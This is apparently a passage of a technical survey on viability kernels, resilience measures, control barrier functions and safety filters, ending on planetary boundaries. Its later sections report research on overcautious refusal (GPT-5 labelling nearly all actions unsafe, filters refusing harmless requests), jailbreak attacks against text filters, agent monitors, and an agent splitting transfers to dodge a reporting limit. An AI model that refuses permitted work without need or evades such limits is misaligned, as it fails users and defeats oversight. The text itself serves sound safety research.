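- In the *reversible* lake, b is 2. The water loses phosphorus so quickly that the lake clears whenever the inflow falls.
- In the *hysteretic* lake, b is 0.8. By the equation above, a clear lake jumps to a murky state once the inflow stays above about 0.51. To clear it again, people have to cut the inflow below about 0.14, far below the level that caused the jump.
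- In the *irreversible* lake, b is 0.4. The jump comes at an inflow of about 0.23, and afterwards the lake bed releases so much phosphorus that the water stays murky even with no inflow at all.

The acceptable set has to satisfy both the lake's manager and the farmers. The water counts as clear if P is at most P_max, which is 0.5 in most of Martin's calculations. The farms are profitable only if L is at least 0.1, and the law caps L at 1.

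The manager cannot change the inflow immediately, because new laws, farming methods and infrastructure take time. Martin therefore treats L as part of the state and lets the manager control only its rate of change, which in most of her calculations is at most 0.1 per unit of time. At that rate, cutting the inflow from 1 to 0.1 takes nine of the 50 units of time she considers.

The kernel grows when managers can act faster. Consider the hysteretic lake when P is 0.25, well within the limit. The equation gives the largest inflow from which the manager can still keep the water clear:

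| Fastest possible cut in inflow, per unit of time | Largest inflow from which the water can stay clear |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 |
| 0.05 | 0.51 |
| 0.1 | 0.57 |
| 0.2 | 0.66 |

With the same water and an inflow of 0.6, the lake is inside the kernel if the manager can cut the inflow by 0.2 per unit of time, but outside it if the limit is 0.1. On this edge of the kernel, the manager must start cutting immediately at the maximum rate.

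The kernel can also fill the whole acceptable set or be empty. In the reversible lake, even the largest legal inflow leads to a P of only about 0.5, so if P_max is 1.2, every acceptable state is in the kernel. In the irreversible lake, even the smallest profitable inflow eventually raises P to 0.25. If people insist on a P below 0.25, the kernel is empty, and no policy can satisfy both them and the farmers for long.

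### Resilience as the inverse of a cost

Martin asks how hard it would be to restore clear water and profitable farms from states outside the kernel. Her simplest measure is the time of crisis, the shortest total time the system must spend outside the acceptable set. Luc Doyen and Saint-Pierre introduced it in 1997. It is awkward to minimise with standard calculus because the quantity being added up jumps whenever the system crosses the border of the set, as *Second-order analysis for the time crisis problem* (2019) points out.

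Martin then defines resilience. Let c(y) be the lowest cost of restoration from state y, and let D(x) be the set of states to which an anticipated disturbance could move the system from x. The resilience of x is

$$R(x) = \frac{1}{\max_{y \in D(x)} c(y)}$$

The manager chooses the lowest-cost recovery from the worst anticipated disturbance. If that disturbance leaves the system in the kernel, the cost is zero and the resilience is infinite. If it could make restoration within the period impossible, the cost is infinite and the resilience is zero.

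The next table gives the time of crisis for lakes where the inflow is already at 0.1, the lowest level the farmers will accept, so the manager can only wait. The times follow from Martin's equation.

| P just after the disturbance | Time of crisis, irreversible lake | Time of crisis, hysteretic lake |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 2.1 | 0.7 |
| 0.85 | 3.7 | 0.9 |
| 0.90 | infinite | 1.1 |
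| 2.00 | infinite | about 10 |

Before the disturbance, the irreversible lake rests at a P of 0.25. If the worst anticipated disturbance adds 0.2 to P, the lake's resilience is infinite. If it adds 0.5, the lake needs 2.1 units of time to clear, and its resilience is a little under 0.5. If it adds 0.65, the lake's resilience is zero.

Costs of this kind are zero in the kernel, finite in states from which the system can return in time, and infinite in all other states. The recoverability threshold is the border of the region where the cost is infinite. For the irreversible lake with an inflow of 0.1, this threshold is at a P of about 0.87.

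The threshold is lower when the inflow is higher, because phosphorus keeps building up while the manager cuts the inflow. It is about 0.76 for an inflow of 0.3 and about 0.38 for an inflow of 0.5, which is below the limit for clear water. A lake with an inflow of 0.5 and a P of 0.45 is clear and surrounded by profitable farms, but the manager can't keep it clear without making the farms unprofitable.

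If the farmers tolerate temporary losses, the best policy is to cut the inflow below the profitable level until the water clears, then raise it again. The more weight people put on clear water relative to those losses, the deeper the cut. Cutting the inflow this way also moves the threshold. In the irreversible lake with an inflow of 0.1, the threshold rises from about 0.87 to about 0.91, so a lake at 0.90 becomes recoverable.

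Martin's measure leaves out the authorities' cost of enforcing the cuts, so a lake can have infinite resilience even if keeping it clear takes constant, expensive effort. Anyone using the measure to set a budget would have to add that cost.

### Disturbances that keep coming

Martin's lake suffers one disturbance and then has time to recover. She acknowledges that real ecosystems rarely get such a break. Doyen and De Lara (2010), in *Stochastic viability and dynamic programming*, instead allow a random shock w in every period. Their stochastic viability kernel contains the states from which some strategy keeps the system acceptable with at least a chosen probability β:

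$$\text{Viab}_\beta = \{x_0 : \text{some strategy gives } \Pr[x(t) \in K \text{ for all } t \le T] \ge \beta\}$$

A strategy is a rule that picks a control for each state and date, so that people can respond to the shocks that have already happened. To find the best one, Doyen and De Lara work backwards from the end. Let V(t, x) be the highest achievable probability of staying acceptable from date t onwards. At the final date, V is 1 for acceptable states and 0 for all others. For earlier dates,

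$$V(t,x) = \max_{u}\, E\big[V(t+1,\, f(x,u,w))\big] \quad \text{if } x \in K, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

The kernel consists of the states whose V at the start is at least β.

Doyen and De Lara give an example with three acceptable positions, −1, 0 and 1. In each period the controller must move the system one step left or right, and a shock then moves it another step left with a probability of 1%, or right with a probability of 1%. From −1 or 1, the controller can step back to 0, and no shock can push the system out. From 0, the controller must step to one side, and a shock in the same direction pushes the system out. Under these rules, the probability of staying inside for 40 periods is about 82%. Doyen and De Lara report about 67%, but their matrix lets the system stay at 0, which the rules do not allow.

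All three positions are in the kernel when β is 80%, but the kernel is empty when β is 90%, even though no single period carries more than a 1% risk. Requiring certainty would also leave no acceptable starting point, just as strict limits rule out every choice when all of them carry some risk.

Rougé, Mathias and Deffuant use the probability of resilience, which extends stochastic viability to recovery and is a probabilistic version of the kernel's capture basin. Calculating it requires a probability distribution for the shocks, so it does not help when nobody can estimate how likely the worst shocks are.

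De Lara proposes a more general framework that can do without probabilities. People decide which entire paths, including the controls applied along the way, count as a recovery, and he calls a set of such paths a recovery regime. A state is resilient if some strategy that uses only the information available at each decision produces paths within the regime. People can require this for every shock on a list, or with a given probability. If experts disagree about the probabilities, people can require the strategy to meet the requirement under each expert's estimate.

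For example, a port might accept two years with a stock below 50 units, but no more. Checking this condition requires stock levels from more than one year. Ordinary viability theory can handle it if the modeller adds the number of bad years so far to the state, as De Lara acknowledges, but every added variable makes the kernel harder to compute.

De Lara also distinguishes the time of crisis from the date after which the system stays acceptable for good. If the stock is too small in years one, two and six, the time of crisis is three years, but the stock is acceptable for good only after the end of year six. A port whose lenders will wait only five years needs to know the second figure. The framework's weakness is that De Lara offers no general method for finding a resilient strategy. The backward calculation above relies on shocks that are independent from one period to the next, which his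 framework does not assume.

### Learning which actions are viable

These calculations all need a model, and often nobody has a good one. Heim and colleagues therefore let a simulated machine learn from failures. For each action in each state, their algorithm estimates how many viable actions will remain afterwards. An action that leads straight to failure scores zero. In the spaceship example, once the ship has tried all three moves from state 4 and crashed each time, state 4 has no viable actions left. The next time the ship drops from state 3 to state 4, that move also scores zero, so the learner repeats the steps of the deletion algorithm through experience.

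To limit the damage, the algorithm keeps to actions within a cautious estimate of what is viable and tries those whose outcomes are least certain. On a version of the spaceship with continuous heights, it came close to the true answer after 250 trials, 8% of which ended in failure. A simulated running robot also failed in 8% of 500 trials. Heim and colleagues recommend the method where failures are "costly but not critical". It is therefore unsuitable for the thresholds that matter most, such as the critical size of a port's fish stock, because a destroyed stock cannot be restored for another trial.

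Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, have most failures happen in a learned model instead of the real environment. They train several models on an initial set of data. Where the models disagree, their predictions are unreliable, so the method treats those regions as failures. It then trains a safety filter, which replaces dangerous actions with safer ones, entirely inside the learned models. With the filter in place, the machine can explore the real environment near the edge of the region where the models are reliable. The new data improve the models, so the reliable region grows and the next filter can be less restrictive.

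They tested the method in simulation on a cart that balances a pole and on a two-legged walker described by 17 variables, more than most methods based on viability can handle. It caused at least 100 times fewer failures during training than the three methods they compared it with. On the cart, no training run had more than one failure. However, the method performed worse than a similar one with no safety mechanism, and the walker's performance stopped improving because the reliable region grew slowly.

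This is a practical way to approach a threshold from the safe side, but its safety depends on the learned models being right wherever they agree. Models trained on the same data can agree and still be wrong, particularly about abrupt changes missing from the data. Someone must also specify in advance which states count as failures.

### Objections and replies

People have to choose the acceptable set, because the mathematics does not determine it. Martin admits that people who want a clear lake today may prefer, a few years later, to use it to absorb nutrients. With a sharp limit, a P of 0.49 is acceptable and a P of 0.51 is a failure. Her costs soften this distinction, because a day above the limit adds almost nothing to them. The calculation can also show people what their choices imply. If the kernel is empty, the things they want cannot be sustained together, so they need to give something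 up, and who gives it up is a political question.

A more serious problem is that a state belongs to the kernel if *some* course of action works, even if no real manager would follow it. Martin assumes that the authorities can choose any permitted control, switch whenever they like and afford the expense. She calls the resulting cost "the most optimistic prediction". Even a short delay can make it wrong. Suppose the hysteretic lake has an inflow of 0.5 and a P of 0.25, and the manager can cut the inflow by 0.1 per unit of time. The lake is inside the kernel, but if the manager waits one unit of time before starting, P climbs to about 0.46, and the lake will turn murky for a while even if the manager then makes the best possible cuts.

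Modellers can account for human limits by lowering the maximum rate of cuts, adding a delay, or treating mistakes as disturbances. Kittel and colleagues also compute a separate kernel for the system when nobody manages it. Martin suggests using a range of values for imprecisely known parameters, such as b, and treating the problem as a game in which the manager responds to the worst possible disturbances. Each of these changes makes the kernel smaller and more believable, though they may leave it empty.

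If the model is right and even a perfect manager could not save the system from some state, a real manager cannot save it either. A capture basin calculated for perfect managers is therefore better evidence about which states are lost than about which are safe. A safety margin based on it should include extra room for delay and error.

Critics can also object that the kernel does not rank the states inside it. In the spaceship example, states 1 and 3 both belong to the kernel, but in state 3 a single wrong move dooms the ship. Martin's resilience also doesn't distinguish between two states if both would stay in the kernel after the worst anticipated disturbance. One remedy is to increase the disturbance until the cost is no longer zero. The irreversible lake at its resting point of 0.25 can absorb a sudden increase of up to 0.25, and people can compare this limit with the limits for other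 states.

Heim and colleagues rank states by the number of viable actions. With both thrust levels working, states 1 and 2 have three viable actions each, and state 3 has one. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) found in *Viability of Future Actions* that controllers which preserve many viable actions cope better with errors. They rewarded simulated machines for keeping their choice of actions varied and penalised them for failing. Fewer actions are safe near a failure, so the machines learned to stay further away from it. In tests on a pendulum and a hopping robot, stronger rewards for variety let the machines withstand more random error in their actions than they had met in training. But the robot hopped more slowly and sometimes learned to stand still.

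The number of viable actions is only a rough guide to safety, because one safe action that operators have practised may protect a system better than ten they would never think of. The number also doesn't measure how close a state is to the edge of the safe set. To measure this, control engineers often use a function that is positive inside the set and falls to zero at its edge, which is the idea behind control barrier functions.

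## Control barrier functions and safety filters

A self-driving car's steering program issues many commands a second, and engineers need a rule that can test each one before the car carries it out. Control barrier functions provide such a rule. A safety filter is a mechanism that uses one to check each proposed action and replaces any that would make later failure unavoidable.

### The barrier condition

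Let h be a function of the state that is positive inside a safe set, zero on its edge and negative outside it. It is a control barrier function if, from every state in the set, some available control satisfies

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha h$$

The engineer chooses α, a positive number per unit of time. The condition lets h fall, but more and more slowly as it gets smaller. If α is 0.5 per second, h can fall by at most 5 a second when it is 10, and by at most 0.5 a second when it is 1. As long as the controls satisfy the condition,

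$$h(t) \ge h(0)\,e^{-\alpha t}$$

The right-hand side shrinks towards zero but never reaches it, so a system that starts inside the safe set stays there.

In *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026) trace the idea to a theorem by Nagumo. For a smooth h, a system can stay in the set forever if and only if, at every point on the edge, some control keeps h from falling. Engineers can therefore check the set point by point instead of examining every path the system might take.

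### A car approaching an obstacle

Suppose a car is d metres from a stationary obstacle, travels at v metres per second and can brake at up to a metres per second squared. It needs v²/(2a) metres to stop, so a suitable function is

$$h = d - \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

The safety margin h is the gap, in metres, that would remain if the car braked as hard as it could from now on. At 20 m/s, 50 metres from the obstacle and with 5 m/s² of braking, the car needs 40 metres to stop, so h is 10 metres. The recoverability threshold is at h = 0.

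The distance d alone would not work as a barrier function, because when a car reaches the obstacle at speed, d is zero and no amount of braking can immediately stop d from falling.

If the car brakes at a rate b, h changes at the rate −v(1 − b/a). It falls by v metres a second without braking and stays constant at full braking. Putting this into the barrier condition gives the least braking that the filter will accept:

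$$b \ge a\left(1 - \frac{\alpha h}{v}\right)$$

With α = 0.5 per second, this is 5 × (1 − 0.25) = 3.75 m/s². The filter then picks the permitted command closest to the proposed one, so it raises braking of 2 m/s² to 3.75 m/s² and leaves braking of 4.5 m/s² unchanged.

The choice of α determines how early the filter steps in. These figures are for a car travelling at 20 m/s:

| α, per second | Distance at which the filter starts to require braking | Least braking required at 50 m |
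|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 240 m | 4.75 m/s² |
| 0.5 | 80 m | 3.75 m/s² |
| 1 | 60 m | 2.5 m/s² |
| 2 | 50 m | none yet |

This assumes that the car reacts immediately. If the sensors and computer take half a second to respond, the car travels another 10 metres before it starts to slow, which uses up the whole margin. It can then avoid the obstacle only by braking at the full 5 m/s² until it stops, and a longer delay would make the collision unavoidable. An engineer who knows the delay can allow for it by subtracting the distance the car covers in that time from h.

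### The closest approach to failure

For a car on a straight road, anyone can write down h. For more complicated machines, engineers can calculate a suitable function by a method called Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis. They start with a function l(x) that measures how far a state is from failure and is negative once the system has failed. The value function is

$$V(x) = \max_{\text{controls}} \; \min_{t \ge 0} \; l(x(t))$$

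The value function V gives the closest the system will come to failure if the controller makes the best possible choices. In the car example, l is the distance to the obstacle. The best choice is to brake fully, which leaves a gap of 10 metres, so V is 10. The function h from the previous example was this same value function.

The calculation can also include disturbances. In *On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Borquez, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023) assume the controller faces the worst possible disturbance. If the brakes might deliver anything between 4 and 5 m/s², the worst case is 4 m/s². The car then needs all 50 metres to stop, and V drops from 10 to 0.

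The states where V is zero or more form the largest safe set, because from any state where V is negative, no control can prevent a failure. Without disturbances, this set is the viability kernel of the states that have not failed. The value function also measures how far inside the kernel a state lies.

If time passes in steps and f(x, u) is the next state, the value function satisfies

$$V(x) = \min\left\{\, l(x),\; \max_u V(f(x,u)) \right\}$$

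The value V of a state is its present distance from failure or the best value the system can reach in one step, whichever is smaller. A computer can solve this equation on a grid, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of variables, as it does for viability kernels. For a simulated rocket with six variables, Borquez and colleagues trained a neural network to approximate V. Training took about two hours on one graphics card. They then calculated a statistical bound on the network's error.

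An ordinary control barrier function often protects a smaller set. Suppose a cautious engineer assumes the brakes deliver 4 m/s² when they actually deliver 5. For a car 45 metres away travelling at 20 m/s, the engineer's h is −5, although the car could stop with 5 metres to spare. Such a function is easier to construct than V, but it rules out some states from which the car could recover. *Safety with Agency* (Lidard et al., 2025) notes that V is itself a valid barrier function for the largest safe set if it is smooth enough.

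A barrier filter tends to make smaller corrections earlier than a filter based on V, which usually leaves the controller alone until V reaches zero and then takes over completely. In the car example, the filter based on V would do nothing until the car was 40 metres from the obstacle and then brake at full force. Wang and colleagues warn that such switching can make a machine move erratically if its controller keeps steering it back to where V is zero.

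Oh and colleagues tested whether people notice the difference between a filter that corrects them smoothly and one that takes over at the last moment. For the smooth correction, they used a barrier filter with a value function learned from a realistic racing simulator, without access to the simulator's equations. In a study with 83 participants, drivers with this filter were safer and more satisfied than drivers without help, and felt no less in control. Compared with drivers using the last-moment filter, they felt more comfortable and more in control, and were at least as safe.

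### Where filters fail

A filter's guarantee holds only for the model it uses. Suppose the road is wet and the brakes deliver only 3.5 m/s² instead of 5. The car now needs about 57 metres to stop, so at 50 metres the collision is already unavoidable. The filter still calculates an h of 10 metres and calls for 3.75 m/s², but the brakes supply 3.5 and the car hits the obstacle at about 7 m/s.

Limits on a machine's controls make barrier functions harder to design, because the machine must have a strong enough response at every state in the safe set. At any state where it doesn't, the filter's calculation has no solution. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) therefore lists a fallback for failed calculations among a filter's requirements, along with corrective actions that the machine can carry out and up-to-date estimates of the state. In the car example, a position measurement that is half a second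 old overstates the margin by 10 metres. The survey also describes systems in which a planned series of actions expires after a set time, after which the machine needs a new check to carry it out.

Another way to check a command is to simulate whether a prescribed backup controller could still recover after it, as in *SAFTER* (2026). This avoids calculating the largest safe set, but it rejects states from which only a different controller could recover.

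Filters learned from data can also be badly wrong about states missing from that data, and they usually protect against only one kind of failure. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) note in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* that engineers typically have to redesign or retrain a filter when the safety requirement changes. They trained a filter for simulated robot arms that accepts requirements in ordinary language, such as avoiding a particular object. The filter reduced violations, but it generalized only partly to requirements it had not been trained on.

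Engineers can guard against many of these errors by designing for the worst case, but the filter can then restrict the machine so much that it is useless. If a car's filter had to allow for any pedestrian stepping into the road at any moment, the car could never drive at 20 m/s with a pedestrian less than 40 metres ahead. Engineers therefore limit the behaviour they plan for, and the guarantee does not cover anyone who behaves differently.

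### From machines to conversations

The most direct way to use these filters with a language model is to let the model propose commands for a machine. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026) describes how a barrier filter can then adjust each command before the machine carries it out. The filter doesn't have to process language, because h depends only on the machine's physical state.

But a language model can also cause harm through what people do with its answers. Bajcsy and Fisac (2024), in *Human-AI Safety*, proposed extending safety filters to these cases, and later work on filters for language-model agents builds on their proposal. In one of their examples, a child asks a chatbot for help preparing food. The chatbot suggests taking a bowl, and the child puts a metal one in the microwave. The suggestion isn't offensive or obviously dangerous, but a filter that could predict what might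 happen next would change it to specify a microwave-safe bowl.

Bajcsy and Fisac distinguish people's values, which an AI system should promote as well as it can, from their critical needs, which it must never violate. The system is safe if it keeps meeting those needs. The state must therefore include the outside world, the AI system's internal state, and people's beliefs and intentions, which the system cannot observe directly.

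They argue that safety should hold for any conceivable human behaviour, including "appropriately pessimistic" cases. How pessimistic to be is still an open problem. Physics limits how hard a car can brake, but a person might do almost anything after reading an answer. A filter that guarded against every possibility would block almost everything, while one that assumed users were sensible would have let the child take the metal bowl.

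### Filters trained on consequences

Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), a group that includes Bajcsy and Fisac, then built such a filter, called ReGuard, in *From Refusal to Recovery*. They trained a small language model to estimate a value function from text descriptions of a situation. During training, the model tried actions in a simulator and learned from the outcomes, such as how close a car came to an obstacle. It learned both to judge proposed actions and to suggest a safer action when needed.

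They tested ReGuard in three simulated settings. In the first, a language model steered a car around obstacles using a written description of the scene. Pandya and colleagues compared systems that did all the steering themselves:

| System | Reached the goal | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Filter with access to the true state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Model trained on another language model's safety judgements | 44.4% | 55.6% |
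| GPT-5, with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

ReGuard did much better than the general-purpose models and came fairly close to the filter that had access to the true state. GPT-5 classified nearly every action as unsafe, recognising 92% of unsafe actions but only 2% of safe ones. ReGuard recognised 99% of safe actions but only 56% of unsafe ones, because it overestimated its ability to recover. This is a serious weakness in a filter, because it would approve many actions from which it could not recover. The general-purpose models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better.

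Pandya and colleagues also used ReGuard as a filter for other language models that were steering the car. They compared it with LlamaGuard, a filter that detects unsafe outputs, which they had retrained for driving. LlamaGuard had the lowest failure rate, but only because it ended the simulation whenever it detected danger. With LlamaGuard, the car reached its goal no more often than without a filter.

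They then gave LlamaGuard a recovery controller that drove well on its own, but the car reached its goal only slightly more often. LlamaGuard had learned to predict only whether the next action would cause a crash, so its warnings came too late. Similarly, a monitor that predicts one second ahead in a car travelling at 20 m/s gives its first warning 20 metres from the obstacle, but the car needs 40 metres to stop. The study's most useful result is that a monitor's warnings have to come early enough for the available recovery method to work.

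The second setting was an online shop, where an agent had to bring a shopping cart's total below a $50 budget and could remove at most five items. ReGuard and GPT-4o each succeeded with seven of eight starting carts, and the model ReGuard was built from succeeded with five. Eight carts are too few to show much, but the result suggests that a capable model may need no special training for simple recovery tasks.

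In the third setting, ReGuard advised a simulated driver, played by another language model. With its advice, the share of trips that reached the goal rose from 44.9% to 64.2%, and the share that failed fell from 54.7% to 25.4%. ReGuard intervened in 62% of steps. With a driver who listened only to advice that seemed urgent, the share of successful trips rose from 26.4% to 41.6%, and ReGuard intervened in 72% of steps. Pandya and colleagues gave ReGuard the correct action each time, so this experiment tested only whether it could persuade the driver.

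ReGuard depends on a simulator that reliably shows which outcomes are harmful. Such simulators exist for driving, but Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that many other tasks lack them.

### Filters on text

Other researchers apply barrier functions to the text itself, which is easier because they can use existing collections of harmful and harmless answers. *Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) trains a barrier function to be positive for a language model's hidden states when an answer is safe and negative when it is unsafe. Hidden states are the numbers the model calculates internally as it produces each piece of text. If a hidden state violates the barrier condition while the model is writing, the method, BarrierSteer, changes it by the smallest amount that satisfies the condition.

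BarrierSteer reduced the success rate of nine kinds of attack from 51% to under 1% on Ministral-8B, one of the four models tested. It was less effective against attacks designed to defeat it. Their success rate fell from 74% to about 20% on Ministral-8B, but only from 70% to 53% on Gemma-2-9B.

The cost depends on α. On the small model Qwen2-1.5B, Tran and colleagues found:

| α | Attacks designed to defeat the defence that succeed | Harmless requests refused | Score on a general knowledge test |
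|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 62% | 28% | 56% |
| 0.01 | 25% | 29% | 56% |
| 0.1 | 13% | 60% | 50% |
| 1 | 3% | 77% | 38% |

A larger α makes BarrierSteer stricter, whereas it made the filter in the car example more lenient, because BarrierSteer often acts on hidden states that have already crossed the edge of the safe set. When h is negative, the barrier condition requires h to rise, and a larger α requires it to rise faster. Even with α at 0.01, the setting Tran and colleagues chose for their main tests, Qwen2-1.5B's score on a mathematics test fell from 25% to 13%, though the other three models' scores fell only slightly.

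A barrier function can let a system come arbitrarily close to the edge. Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, therefore add a minimum distance ε from the limit for toxic text. Their method uses a barrier Lyapunov function, a penalty that grows without bound as h falls towards ε:

$$\log\frac{h}{h-\varepsilon}$$

The filter must also push h back up whenever it drops below a higher target level. For the car, an engineer could get a fixed buffer more simply by subtracting, say, 5 metres from h.

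Singh and colleagues proved their result for an idealised language model that changes continuously, and simulated a very small one that handles two pieces of text. They set ε at 0.1. In 150 trials, the median closest approach to the limit was 0.34, compared with 0.08 for an ordinary barrier filter. No trial crossed the limit, but 1.3% came within ε of it, which the proof rules out. This probably happened because the simulation updated its controls at intervals, while the proof assumes continuous updates. Singh and colleagues make no claim about language models in actual use.

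Both methods protect only against what their classifier counts as harmful text. "Take a bowl" would pass any toxicity test, and so would actions that are harmless one at a time. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (Marín and Chaudhary, 2026) gives the example of an agent that makes five transfers of $4,800 to the same account. Each transfer looks normal, but together they may be an attempt to stay below a reporting limit. Text filters are useful when the text itself is the harm, but they do not measure how close an agent's actions have brought it to an unrecoverable state.

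### Filters built from an agent's records

Many software agents have no good simulator, but they do keep logs of what they did and what happened. Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*, use such logs to limit the probability of irreversible harm, such as deleting a database. They describe an agent's situation with a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether it can change files and whether it is in a protected folder. For each situation, the filter lists the permitted actions. Let V_k(s) be the highest probability of harm within the next k actions, starting from situation s:

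$$V_k(s) = \max_{a \in D(s)} \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, V_{k-1}(s')$$

D(s) is the list of permitted actions, and P gives the probability of each next situation s′. V is 1 once harm has occurred and 0 once the agent has halted. This bound has to hold for every strategy the filter permits, even one chosen to cause harm, so developers can replace the language model without recalculating the bound. The viability kernel, by contrast, requires only one strategy that works.

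Nobody knows P exactly, so Baheri and Wei use the most dangerous probabilities that are still consistent with the logs. Suppose an action has two possible outcomes, one of them harmful, and the filter covers 20 combinations of situation and action. If 1,000 uses of the action caused no harm, their formula still allows for a 5.8% chance of harm on the next use, at 95% confidence. The formula doesn't require a guess about how likely harm is, but reducing the bound to 1% takes about 33,000 uses without harm.

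If the logs contain too few examples of an action, the filter assumes the action will have its worst possible outcome. In a test with files, this protected the agent from a hazard missing from the logs, while a simpler method wrongly certified the agent as safe. But someone has to list every possible outcome of each action in advance, and leaving one out breaks the guarantee.

Baheri and Wei tested the filter with seven controllers, six of them built on language models, and saw no unsafe outcomes in 1,050 runs. If the runs were independent, that result alone would be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 0.3%.

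### Whether stopping is safe

Baheri and Wei assume that an agent can always halt and hand control to a person, and that halting is safe. A filter that permits only halting therefore always meets the limit on harm, but they call it "safe and useless". Their algorithm starts with a less restrictive filter and removes actions one at a time, choosing those that reduce risk most for the least loss of useful work.

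Marín and Chaudhary rely on stopping in a similar way. Their framework, which they base on viability theory, allows an action only if

$$S(x) \ge \hat{B}(x) + \varepsilon$$

In this rule, called the Informational Viability Principle, S is an estimate of the agent's ability to act correctly, B̂ is an estimated upper bound on risks that cannot be observed directly, and ε is a safety margin. B̂ combines signs that the agent's behaviour has drifted, that the system overseeing it treats groups of people differently, and that a series of harmless-looking actions adds up to something harmful.

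The framework also combines several measurements into an index between −1 and 1 and predicts when the index will reach zero. An index of 0.6 that falls by 0.017 a second would reach zero in about 35 seconds. Because the index is an average, it can stay positive after the agent has broken one of the limits, and the prediction then comes too late. Each limit therefore needs a separate check.

As the index falls, an automatic controller can tighten the limits on the agent or stop it, but only a person can loosen them again. Marín and Chaudhary prove that the controller always has a permitted action. The proof works because stopping is always permitted and they count a stopped agent as acceptable. They call the theorem "deliberately weak". It does not show that the agent can keep working safely, and the framework does not model what happens after a stop. They checked the framework against known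 types of failure and worked through two examples by hand, but left measured tests for later work.

Pandya and colleagues object to this assumption. If an agent is steering a car towards an obstacle at high speed and refuses to act, its refusal causes the crash. *Human-AI Safety* similarly argues that in conversations, a filter has to both detect a dangerous input and find a safe way to respond.

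Whether stopping is safe depends on the state it leaves the system in. An agent that edits files in a test folder can usually halt safely at any time, because the files stay as they are until someone looks at them. The assumption that stopping is safe is therefore reasonable for Baheri and Wei's file experiment. But suppose an agent is moving a hospital's records to a new server and halts after shutting down the old one. Doctors have no records until someone finishes the job, and if that takes longer than patients can wait, halting has caused unrecoverable harm. A developer who withdraws a model that people depend on can cause similar problems.

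*Towards Safe World Models* (2026) treats safe stopping as a kind of recovery, which takes more than blocking the current action. In the car example, the car needs 40 metres to brake, and it can stop safely only if h is still positive when braking starts. A software filter can apply the same test by checking, before each step, whether the agent could still halt safely afterwards. If not, the filter should allow the step only if there is a reliable way to finish the task or undo it. For the hospital, this means keeping the old server running until someone has checked the new one.

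## Safe operating space

Viability kernels and safety filters need a model that shows where recovery ends, and nobody has a good enough model of the whole Earth. Earth-system scientists therefore use a simpler method. They choose measurable quantities, estimate roughly where each becomes dangerous, and set a limit well short of that point. *Planetary Boundaries* (Rockström, Steffen and colleagues, 2009) proposed nine such limits and called the region inside them a safe operating space for humanity. The method has since spread to other subjects. For example, a proposal called Silicon Boundaries applies it to the effects of AI on society.

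The acceptable set contains the states of the planet that resemble the Holocene, the fairly stable period of about 10,000 years in which people developed farming and cities. Rockström and colleagues chose it because modern societies depend on those conditions. No civilisation has existed in any other state, though another might also suit people.

### From a danger point to a limit

To set a limit, scientists first choose a boundary variable, the measured quantity that the limit applies to. Most of the literature calls it a "control variable", although people often don't control it directly. Scientists then estimate a zone of uncertainty, the range in which the danger point probably lies, and put the limit at the cautious end. If biologists thought that the critical size of a fish stock lay between 20 and 35 units, they would set the limit at 35. This margin allows for uncertainty about the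 danger point and gives people time to react if they notice that they are approaching it.

For climate change, the boundary variable is the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air, which was about 280 parts per million (ppm) before the industrial revolution. One danger is the loss of the polar ice sheets. Rockström and colleagues set the limit at 350 ppm and the zone at 350 to 550 ppm. *Earth beyond six of nine planetary boundaries* (Richardson, Steffen and colleagues, 2023) uses the same limit but a narrower zone of 350 to 450 ppm, which corresponds to roughly 1°C to 2°C of warming.

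The concentration of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere passed 350 ppm in 1987 and has now reached a record 426 ppm, according to Thompson (2026), in *9 ‘boundaries’ keep Earth livable. We’ve breached 7 of them*. If the danger point is 450 ppm, the remaining margin is 24 ppm, which would last about a decade at the recent rise of two to three ppm a year. If it is 400 ppm, the margin is already gone. Stopping at 350 ppm would have kept the concentration below the danger point in either case, so people would not have needed to know which figure is correct.

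Climate change has a second boundary variable, radiative forcing, which measures how much extra energy the Earth takes in because of human activity. The limit is 1 watt per square metre, and the zone ends at 1.5. The present value is 3.1, according to Globaia's *7 of 9 Planetary Boundaries are breached* (2026), which is far beyond the zone, although the climate is still inside it by the first measure.

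The two zones do not match well. Climate scientists often approximate the forcing from carbon dioxide alone as 5.35 ln(C/280), where C is the concentration in ppm. At 450 ppm this gives about 2.5 watts per square metre, while a forcing of 1.5 corresponds to only about 370 ppm. An exact match is not possible because other gases add to the forcing and some airborne particles reduce it, but the size of the gap shows how rough these estimates are.

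### The nine boundaries

Rockström and colleagues quantified seven of their nine boundaries and judged that humanity had crossed three. Richardson and colleagues were the first to propose limits for all nine. The table gives one variable for each boundary, with the values they reported. The last column gives the findings of the 2026 assessment, as reported in *Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends* (Sangomla, 2026).

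| Process | Boundary variable | Limit | Value reported in 2023 | Verdict in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | Carbon dioxide in the air | 350 ppm | 417 ppm | High risk |
| Biosphere integrity | Extinctions per million species a year | 10 | More than 100 | High risk |
| Nutrient flows | Nitrogen that people take from the air, mainly for farming | 62 million tonnes a year | 190 million tonnes a year | High risk |
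| Novel entities | Share of synthetic chemicals released without adequate safety tests | 0% | Unknown, but well above 0% | High risk |
| Land use | Share of original forest that remains | At least 75% | 60% | Increasing risk |
| Fresh water | Share of land with unusually high or low river flow | 10.2% | 18.2% | Increasing risk |
| Ocean acidification | Saturation of seawater with aragonite, a shell mineral, relative to the preindustrial level | At least 80% | 81% | Increasing risk |
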